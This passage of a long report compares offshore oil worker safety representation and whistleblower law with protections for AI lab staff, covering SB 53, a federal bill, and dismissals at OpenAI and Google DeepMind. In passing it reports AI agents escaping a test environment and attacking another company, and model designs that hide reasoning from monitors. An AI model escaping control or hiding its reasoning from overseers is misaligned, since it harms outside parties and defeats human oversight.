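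### Who speaks to government on AI

Norway's forums have begun to discuss AI, though as a tool oil companies use rather than a product they build. In March 2026 LO asked the Regulatory Forum how to keep responsibility clear when decisions move from people to algorithms, and how workers could have a real say in developing new systems. Later that month, Bergh (2026) told the Safety Forum in *Arbeidstakermedvirkning i utvikling og bruk av nye teknologier som KI* that the regulator had found little effort since 2022 to strengthen worker participation in AI. Members planned a joint statement. Unions have thus had trouble getting a say in AI even where they have had seats for decades.

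Governments deal with the companies that develop AI in several ways, but they rarely set aside a place for the employees.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Place for workers |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | The president and six companies | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Federal officials, who will consult companies and other groups | None named |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | The EU's AI Office, independent experts, AI developers and other interested parties | None reserved |
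| California's frontier AI law, SB 53, 2025 | A consortium to plan a public computing cluster | Seats for labour organisations, but no role in regulating AI developers |

President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to set internal controls over its models, "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work, use an independent outside evaluator, and have a board committee receive reports from all of them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording at length.

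This team is the closest the accord comes to giving staff a role, but its members would be more like safety officers than safety representatives. A researcher outside the team who thought a test had been rushed would have no right under the accord to speak to the outside evaluator or the board committee. Giving staff that right would be a small addition, since the evaluator and the committee have to exist anyway.

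The accord also provides for regular meetings at which the companies will set standards and share good practice, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. These meetings would resemble a tripartite forum attended only by employers. The signatories accept that their commitments may later be worth turning into law. If that happens, the companies will have written the first draft, and their staff, like Norway's unions with the hotel ships, will hear about the plan after employers have worked on it.

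A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list does not include the companies' employees, though a union might get in as a public interest group.

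The EU came closer to an open process when it drafted its code of practice, which AI developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the text between autumn 2024 and July 2025, while hundreds of organisations and individuals commented on drafts. Under the Act, the AI Office may invite developers to take part, and civil society, industry, academics and others may support the work. A union could therefore contribute as one of hundreds of participants, but developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, works with companies by agreement and has no legal duty to consult their staff.

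As of late October 2026, none of these arrangements obliges an authority to hear the employees of AI companies as a group. Whistleblowing laws may require an authority to deal with an individual's report, but only once someone believes something has gone wrong. Staff can also speak in public. On 5 October 2026, witnesses from AI labs and people who had recently left them spoke at a New York City Council hearing on the risks of AI, which the American broadcaster KSAT covered in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

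Witnesses like these can tell legislators things that a company would prefer to leave out. But the council decides whom to hear and when, and a witness has no right to see a draft rule, get a reply or come back. SAFE, by contrast, could return to its lifeboat proposal after two years because it still had its seat. The witnesses' colleagues also did not choose them, so a company can dismiss what a witness says as one person's opinion, and officials cannot easily tell whether it is.

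An authority that wanted regular contact with AI staff would first have to decide who could speak for them. Norway could rely on existing unions, and LO helped to create the Safety Forum before any law required one. Where AI companies have no recognised union, the authority could ask the staff of each company to elect a representative, much as British offshore crews do. It could start by giving these representatives the right to take part in its meetings with the company, which would need no new forum.

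## Protected reporting offshore and in AI companies

A worker with no union or delegate can still go to the regulator alone, and the law can forbid the employer from punishing them for it. Offshore workers needed this protection because an oil company could remove a worker who complained without dismissing them. Some governments have begun to protect AI company staff in a similar way, but two disputes in autumn 2026, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were largely about speech that these laws do not cover.

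### "Not required back"

"Not required back" was an oil company's instruction to a contractor not to send a worker back to its platform. Contractors employed most of the crew, but the oil company controlled who came aboard. If its managers disliked a scaffolder who kept complaining about permits, they could tell the scaffolder's employer to send someone else. The contractor might or might not then find the scaffolder other work. The oil company had not formally dismissed anyone, because it had never employed the scaffolder, and it did not have to record a reason.

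Parliament responded with the Offshore Safety (Protection Against Victimisation) Act 1992, which forbade employers to victimise offshore employees for their work as safety representatives or committee members. This closed the gap that had let an employer remove a representative by ending their job. But the Act applied only to how employers treated their own staff, so it did not cover "not required back" decisions, which came from a company other than the employer. It also did not protect crew members who complained without holding either post.

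A year later Parliament protected employees in every industry who raise safety concerns, and in 1998 it passed a general whistleblowing law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act. The 1998 Act lets agency workers bring a claim against the company that uses their labour if that company largely sets the terms of their work. The Act does not generally protect job applicants, so a worker whom the whole industry avoids may have no claim against a company that refuses to hire them.

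The European Union's Offshore Safety Directive (2013/30/EU) is meant to keep the names of workers who report concerns secret. Article 22 requires each country's regulator to have a way to receive safety and environmental concerns in confidence from anyone, and to investigate them without revealing who sent them. Companies must explain the system to their own and contractors' staff, and mention it in training and notices. Secrecy can protect a worker better than compensation, because an employer cannot punish someone it cannot identify. It works less well when few people could have made the report, such as when an inspector asks about a leaking valve that only three people work near.

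### Reporting a hazard and asking about one

Laws that protect individual reports help a worker who already knows something worrying and decides to report it. They restrict retaliation by the employer, usually by letting a court or tribunal award compensation afterwards. They don't entitle the worker to more information, and they may not require the company to fix the hazard.

An elected representative can ask questions before suspecting a problem. At the Richmond refinery, workers had nothing to report until the pipe leaked. But years before the fire, a representative with a right to see safety documents could have asked whether the refinery had followed its specialists' advice on inspecting such pipes.

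Asking is also less hostile than reporting. A representative who requests the maintenance records every three months is doing what the post requires and accusing nobody. Representatives can pass on a colleague's worry without naming the colleague and raise it again at the next meeting if the answer is poor, whereas a whistleblower usually has to risk a career on one attempt.

Even so, workplaces with representatives need whistleblowing protection. Representatives who fear dismissal will avoid difficult questions, as British offshore workers said in the 1990s. Workers also need another way to report hazards when the representative is a foreman who stood unopposed, or when a danger is too urgent to wait for the next meeting.

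### The Right to Warn letter

The campaign for AI whistleblowers grew out of a contract that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign when he left OpenAI in 2024. It included a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and his refusal put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger legal protection.

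In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblowing laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

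The letter asked companies for four commitments. They would not forbid or punish criticism about risks. They would give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They would let staff discuss risks publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected. And they would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after the other routes had failed. The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would judge whether the other routes had failed. Later laws include parts of the first two.

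### California's law, clause by clause

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, was the first American state law with whistleblowing rules specifically for frontier AI developers. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits it with recognising that staff need a secure way to report concerns and need to know their rights, but thinks its protections fall short.

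The protection applies only to a "covered employee", which the law, as printed on FindLaw, defines as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but it may leave out an engineer who runs the training and notices a model behaving strangely, or a security guard who sees someone copying files.

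According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from the whistleblowing protections, limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the amendments for narrowing who is eligible and weakening safeguards. Leaving out contractors matters because, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, AI companies often hire them for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. By contrast, Britain's 1989 offshore regulations cover contractors' staff.

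A covered employee may report a breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the report is true.

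The report must also go to one of the recipients listed in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025): the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, third-party evaluators, and California's Office of Emergency Services, although developers must report critical safety incidents to that office. According to a summary by the California Legislature, the law exempts employees' reports from public records requests, which reduces the chance that a company will learn who wrote them.

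Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report on the investigation every month, and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. A monthly update is much better than the two years that Norway's SAFE union waited for an answer about lifeboats. But the company still investigates itself, and an anonymous report about an unreleased model may contain details that only a dozen people know, which could reveal who wrote it.

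Developers must tell covered employees about these rights, through workplace notices or in writing every year. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This burden of proof helps employees a great deal, because a company can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal.

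California's general whistleblowing law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees outside the covered group when they report any breach of the law, including breaches of SB 53. An engineer who reports that the company has ignored its published safety plan is therefore probably protected even if SB 53 does not cover them. But only covered employees are protected when they warn about a danger that breaks no rule. The Institute for Law & AI had noted that a special law for AI staff would be largely redundant unless it protected such warnings. SB 53's narrow definition of covered employees therefore denies most staff the main protection the statute adds.

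### The federal bill

In May 2025 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, and co-sponsors from both parties introduced a bill that goes further, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and not only those at AI developers, so a nurse who reported a dangerous AI system at a hospital could be protected too.

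The bill protects reports about security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, breaches of federal law involving AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Sayidali and colleagues praise the last category because it does not require a breach of the law. But it does require the company to have failed to respond properly, so an employee who writes to a regulator the day after discovering a danger might have to show a reasonable belief that the company was already mishandling it. Protected reports can go to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or managers and colleagues who have the authority to act.

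An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. An employee who won would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. For example, a researcher on $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million in back pay before interest. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the employee into private arbitration first.

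Employees could misjudge the deadline for filing a claim. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, but the bill applies that limit to the court case. An employee must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor under the procedure of an aviation safety law, which allows 90 days. The bill does not set a longer period for the complaint, so an employee who waited a year might lose the claim.

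The bill went to the Senate committee that deals with labour, and 22 groups wrote to its chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed almost the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If neither passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

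### New York, Illinois, Europe and Britain

New York's general whistleblowing law protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it covers former employees and many contractors. Workers must normally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include imminent and serious danger. Since January 2025 Illinois has also protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only state that protects more than reports of law-breaking. Neither law mentions AI, but an employee in either state may be better protected than most AI staff in California.

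Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. They may report through the company's own channel or straight to an authority, which must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The directive protects going public only in limited cases, such as when the authority has failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it to send encrypted reports in any official EU language and exchange messages with officials, all without giving their names. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool too, but the directive may be little help if a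 Californian employer then dismisses them.

In Britain, a protected disclosure is information that a worker reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a danger to any individual's health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law. Workers can tell their employer or a regulator on an official list. Under stricter conditions, they can tell others, including the press. Because Britain has no single AI regulator, an AI researcher who wanted to tell a regulator would first have to work out which listed body deals with the danger.

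| Law | Who is protected | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Only if it results from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, federal authorities, some managers and colleagues |
| California, section 1102.5 | All employees | No | Government agencies, managers |
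| New York, general law | Employees, former employees, many contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Public bodies, managers |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | Yes, if substantial and specific | Public bodies, managers |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the company has not responded properly | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
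| EU directive | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants | Generally no | Company channel, authorities; the public in limited cases |
| Britain | Employees and many other workers | Yes, if it endangers someone's health or safety | Employer, listed regulators; others under stricter conditions |

### Dangers that break no law

An offshore worker who reports a serious danger is usually also reporting a breach of the law. Britain's 1974 Act requires employers to protect their workers, and other people affected by the work, as far as is reasonably practicable. The safety case rules add a duty to identify and control major hazards. A company that could reasonably have fixed a hazard and did not has probably broken one of these duties, so a law that protects only reports of law-breaking still covers most of the dangers a worker might see.

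American law has no equivalent general duty to control the dangers of a frontier AI model. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the problem with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. They conclude that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had realised beforehand that the model could break out of its test environment and had told a government body.

Lawmakers can address this by protecting warnings about danger directly, as Britain, New York and the federal bill do. Employees then have to judge, often on weak evidence, whether a danger is serious and specific enough to be protected, and a court may later disagree. Sayidali and colleagues reply that courts have applied the "substantial and specific" standard to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe to happen first.

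Alternatively, lawmakers can place duties on the company, so that neglecting a danger becomes a breach. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public, and a worker in Europe can report a failure to do so as a breach. SB 53 does this to a lesser extent by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Staff can then report a company for breaking its own promises, though the company can limit this by promising less.

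### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report.

The background was a disagreement about model design. Many recent models write out their reasoning as they work, and staff can check this text for signs of trouble. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper urging companies to preserve this ability. In summer 2026 they and Wang raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could be more capable but harder to understand or control. Balesni circulated a proposal for companies to agree to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and discussed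 it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside the company, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

Korbak worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had named him to the team, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

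On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called them to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

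The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the article. They say OpenAI never told them in writing what information they were accused of mishandling. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

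OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", not because they had raised safety concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its explanation that its work requires a high degree of trust. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI alleged a "pattern of misconduct" without publishing details.

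The published evidence isn't enough to show who is right. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding a leak about its most valuable designs. Disappearing messages make it impossible to check what someone sent, which also prevents an innocent employee from proving their innocence. But OpenAI gave no written reasons, which makes its own account just as hard to check, and it had asked Korbak to work with METR.

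The case resembles earlier ones at OpenAI. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. In each case outsiders have two conflicting accounts and little evidence for choosing between them.

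If the three worked in California, SB 53 might partly protect them. They worked on safety, so they may well count as covered employees. Their warnings to managers could be protected if they reasonably believed that the new designs posed a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. If a court found that these warnings contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to produce strong evidence of its other reasons. But SB 53 does not protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt, and the federal bill wouldn't either, since neither covers reports to outside evaluators.

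The White House accord, which OpenAI signed two days before the dismissals, relies on outside evaluators. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by whistleblower advocates, that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. This assumes that the researchers' account is correct, but the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking even if it isn't. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If staff tell evaluators only what they feel safe saying, the evaluators will miss some of what staff know.

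Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has partly done this. Under its agreement with METR, as Hindustan Times describes it, Anthropic gives METR's staff access like an employee's and tells its own staff to share information with them, except for categories such as model designs. Legislators could go further by adding approved evaluators to the list of people who may receive a protected report. British law already gives offshore safety representatives a comparable right to write directly to an inspector.

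The researchers' underlying concern would still be difficult to fit into a whistleblowing law. A design that hides a model's reasoning doesn't hurt anyone by itself, but it makes other problems harder to notice. Similarly, Occidental's practice of leaving Piper Alpha's fire pumps on manual could not start a fire, but it made one harder to fight. A court might struggle to call either a specific danger. Offshore, a representative can raise such a practice during consultation on the safety case without proving that harm is imminent.

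### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

The dispute at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, concerned what staff may say after they leave. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a scientist who had also resigned, published the clause from an agreement he signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he said that it had no exemption for protected disclosures, and that he had raised this formally in September without result.

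British law limits such clauses. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. A DeepMind researcher who reasonably believed that a model endangered people's safety could therefore tell the appropriate regulator despite the clause, even though Google did not mention an exemption.

But section 43J does not cancel the rest of the clause. Someone who says Google should not work with a particular army is expressing an opinion about its business, and usually isn't disclosing information about wrongdoing or danger. The same is probably true of a former employee who says the company is developing AI too fast. Telling a newspaper about a real danger is protected only under the stricter conditions. A researcher would need a lawyer to know which remarks were safe, and many people would keep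 quiet. One current employee told The Washington Post that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was to intimidate.

Google responded within two weeks. On 30 October an executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and on 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had removed the post-employment restriction from new contracts. Google also said that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through internal channels. Existing contracts did not change, and Google did not say in its statement whether it would amend them. The executive's assurance makes a lawsuit less likely, but staff with existing contracts want a written change because future managers could decide to enforce the clause.

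Some staff found the clause in their own contracts only after Liguori's interview, and dozens then joined a discussion of it on an internal messaging system. Kirsch had already made a formal disclosure as an individual and says it changed nothing. A representative with a right to see the standard contract could have raised the clause for everyone who had signed it, without waiting for somebody to resign.

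## How employment in AI labs differs from work offshore

The 1989 regulations covered offshore crews who mostly worked for contractors, rarely had a union behind them and were easy to replace. AI researchers are scarce, often very well paid, and usually own shares in the company they work for. The best of them can put far more pressure on an employer than an offshore scaffolder could. But labour law helps them less, because it mainly protects workers who act over their own working conditions, and the dangers of AI fall mostly on other people.

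### Who is in danger

The crew of Piper Alpha slept on the same platform as the faulty pump. A refinery also endangers its neighbours, and after the Richmond fire far more people outside the refinery than inside it sought medical treatment. AI labs differ even more from offshore platforms, because their staff work in offices and the harm can fall on other companies. OpenAI's agents attacked another company when they got out of control in July 2026.

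Lab employees may also object to work they have no part in. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts, had been using machine learning to route electricity through power grids, according to HR News' *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She first heard of Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, when the company dismissed American colleagues for protesting against it. Unlike a rigger worried about a corroded pipe, she could not inspect what worried her.

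Some staff believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, themselves included. Even if they are right, they face that danger as members of the public rather than as employees, since they would be no safer in another job. This distinction matters a lot in American labour law.

### Pay, shares and scarcity

Labs pay researchers partly in shares, which usually vest, or become theirs, in stages over several years. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

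Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher receives $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years, and the company then triples in value. If the researcher resigns after one year, they keep shares worth $3 million and give up $9 million. The better the company does, the more money they give up by leaving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over its safety practices, left before his shares had vested, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Offshore contract workers also had a lot to lose by speaking up, but they rarely had a stake in the oil company's profits. Shares may also affect how staff judge a risk.

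AI researchers are scarce, which gives them power as well as higher pay. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation if they want to keep their best people. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the company's union, Steinhorn (2026) reports that DeepMind worries so much about losing staff that it has not laid anyone off in years.

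In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and the company eventually gave it up. *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (The National, 2026) reports that in 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees who had taken part in protests against Project Nimbus. Current and former staff told Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened their position since 2018. Bargaining power may differ between employees, because a large AI company employs some people whom a rival would hire immediately and many more whom it would not.

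AI researchers who are in demand can often join another lab if they fall out with their own, whereas offshore workers whom oil companies marked "not required back" could find the whole North Sea closed to them. But researchers who leave can no longer observe the hazard at their old lab. The lab also loses a critic, and the colleagues who stay know less about what worried the person who left.

### Contractors and visas

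Most of Piper Alpha's crew worked for contractors. AI labs generally employ the people who design and train their models, but contractors do much of the related work, such as red-teaming models or writing material for them. A safety representative elected only by a lab's own employees would therefore leave out some of the people who see models misbehave.

American law is starting to deal with companies that control workers employed by another firm. In April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector labour law, found that Google had unlawfully refused to bargain over employees of the consultancy Accenture who worked on Google contracts. The Alphabet Workers Union (2026), which organises staff at Google and its contractors, welcomed the ruling. A similar duty to bargain offshore would have made it harder for an oil company to have a contractor's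 worker removed from a platform.

Visas can make an employee as dependent on one company as an offshore contractor was. The H-1B visa, which American technology companies use to hire foreign specialists, ties the holder's right to stay to a sponsoring employer. A holder who loses the job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under federal immigration rules, joining a strike does not by itself violate the terms of the visa. But even an illegal dismissal starts the 60 days, and a legal challenge takes much longer. A famous researcher will probably find a new sponsor in time, but an ordinary engineer with children at school may decide not to sign a letter raising safety concerns.

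### Work that AI agents now do

Workers on platforms and in refineries often find hazards because their job takes them past the equipment, as it did for the operator who found the leak at Richmond. In AI labs, software increasingly does the work that would let a person notice a hazard.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company produced both figures itself and used its own models to rate the research.

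The 80% figure for code is consistent with engineers writing as much as they did before. If Claude writes four times as much on top of that, the total is five times as large, and each engineer is responsible for five times as much code. Someone approving it in bulk is less likely to notice something odd. Unlike an offshore pipe, though, an agent can leave a detailed record of what it does, so a few people could still catch a lot if the company gave them time to look.

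Automation could also weaken researchers' power by making them less scarce. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they wanted a union now, before companies could claim that AI had made researchers replaceable too.

### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives employees the right to form unions, to bargain, and to engage in "other concerted activities" for their "mutual aid or protection". Concerted activity usually means two or more employees acting together, with or without a union, though one employee can also act on behalf of others. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that the Act protected seven non-union workers who had walked out of Washington Aluminum's machine shop in Baltimore on a bitterly cold day after its furnace failed. The company could not dismiss them, even though they had broken its rule against leaving without permission.

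An employee fired for concerted activity has six months to complain to the National Labor Relations Board. The Board can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay, but it has no general power to fine the company.

The Act excludes supervisors, whom it defines as people with real discretion to do things like hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct "other employees". A research lead who decides what four colleagues work on may well be a supervisor, and the company could then lawfully dismiss the lead for helping to organise the team. If the company replaced the four colleagues with AI agents, the lead might regain protection, because agents are not employees.

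The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help to make company policy. In 1980 it ruled that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because in practice they decided what to teach, how to grade and whom to admit. Curi describes AI companies as former research labs whose scientists challenge executives and help to shape policy. A company facing a union could use that influence to argue that its senior researchers are managers too. The Board would look at what they do and give little weight to their titles, so nobody can say in advance how many of a lab's staff the Act leaves out.

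The words "mutual aid or protection" are an even bigger obstacle, because they refer to people's interests as employees. In 2004 the Board refused to protect nursing home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building, because the staff were concerned about the residents rather than their own conditions. If they had complained that the heat was making them ill, the outcome might have been different. A lab employee who warns that a model could hurt the public is in much the same position.

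Another federal law, passed in 1947, protects people who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their own place of employment. It resembles the stop-work authority that offshore workers have, but it doesn't cover dangers outside the workplace. It would not protect a researcher who stops work on a training run because the model might later attack a power grid.

Staff who criticise their employer in public also risk dismissal. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld a television station's dismissal of technicians who, during a labour dispute, had handed out leaflets that attacked its programmes but did not mention the dispute. AI staff who call their company's model dangerous would therefore be safer if they linked the criticism to their own working conditions, even if those were not their main concern.

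| What AI staff might do | Would the 1935 Act protect them? |
|---|---|
| Two engineers jointly ask for a promise that managers will not punish staff who raise concerns | Yes, because the request concerns their own treatment |
| A safety team strikes because it has too few people to do its work | Probably, since staffing affects workloads |
| Researchers strike to stop a training run that they think endangers the public | Probably not |
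| A research lead who can hire and discipline colleagues joins any of these | Generally not, because the lead is a supervisor |

If employees at an AI lab won a recognised union, the company would have to bargain over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", but it could usually refuse to discuss core business decisions, such as whether to train a particular model.

### Scott Alexander's case for organising

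In November 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that safety-minded staff should organise anyway, and that they can do so without formal recognition. He thinks two or more employees could announce an "OpenAI Safety Union", or a "Research Council" if that sounds less hostile, and the protection for concerted activity would apply, so the company could not dismiss them for belonging to it, planning demands together or striking over working conditions.

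Alexander points out that many safety issues are also workplace issues. Protection for whistleblowers, outside audits and the size of safety teams all affect employees directly. So does the prospect that AI will automate their jobs, an issue that might attract colleagues who are not worried about safety. If an issue has no connection with working conditions, staff can still strike over it, but the law will not stop the company from dismissing them. He doesn't think this matters much, because a lab that dismissed dozens of its best researchers would struggle to replace them and would make national news.

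His most ambitious idea is that staff at rival companies could agree on limits that the companies could not. Suppose OpenAI's management wants to build a looped transformer, which is harder to monitor than other models, and says that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they said yes, and OpenAI's staff promised to do the same at OpenAI, neither company would have to fear that the other would build one first. Rival companies that agreed to hold back a product would risk breaking antitrust law, which treats agreements between workers more leniently.

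Alexander also thinks organised staff could hold companies to their promises, such as a promise to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He thinks this would help even executives whom the staff already trust, because outsiders have more reason to believe a promise if someone inside the company could expose a breach.

He concedes several limits. A union that wins a formal vote can force the company to bargain, but it then faces closer legal scrutiny over whether it sticks to working conditions. Companies may hire permanent replacements for strikers. The argument that the end of the world would also ruin working conditions at AI labs probably fails, because the disaster would have to harm those conditions more than everything else. The deal between OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff might be illegal, especially if it looked like a disguised agreement between the two chief executives,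 and companies such as Meta and DeepSeek could build the model anyway. He would still welcome borderline cases because he expects the publicity to help and the penalties to be weak.

Alexander's post leaves out the exclusion of supervisors and managers, which considerably weakens the legal part of his argument. The dozen star researchers a company would most fear losing are also among the people most likely to lead teams or shape company policy, so the law may protect them least. He could answer that they don't need legal protection because they are so hard to replace. But less famous staff, whom a company could replace, do need it, and he offers them only the ordinary law, which excludes public risk.

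OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 suggests that companies will sometimes let scarce people go, although losing three is much easier than losing dozens. Alexander expects that automation could start to make researchers obsolete as soon as 2027, so he urges them to act quickly. He also notes that human-level AI might arrive before lawsuits are resolved. Slow lawsuits would help organisers whose deal a court might eventually forbid, but hurt a dismissed researcher waiting for a court to restore their job.

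### The union drive at Google DeepMind

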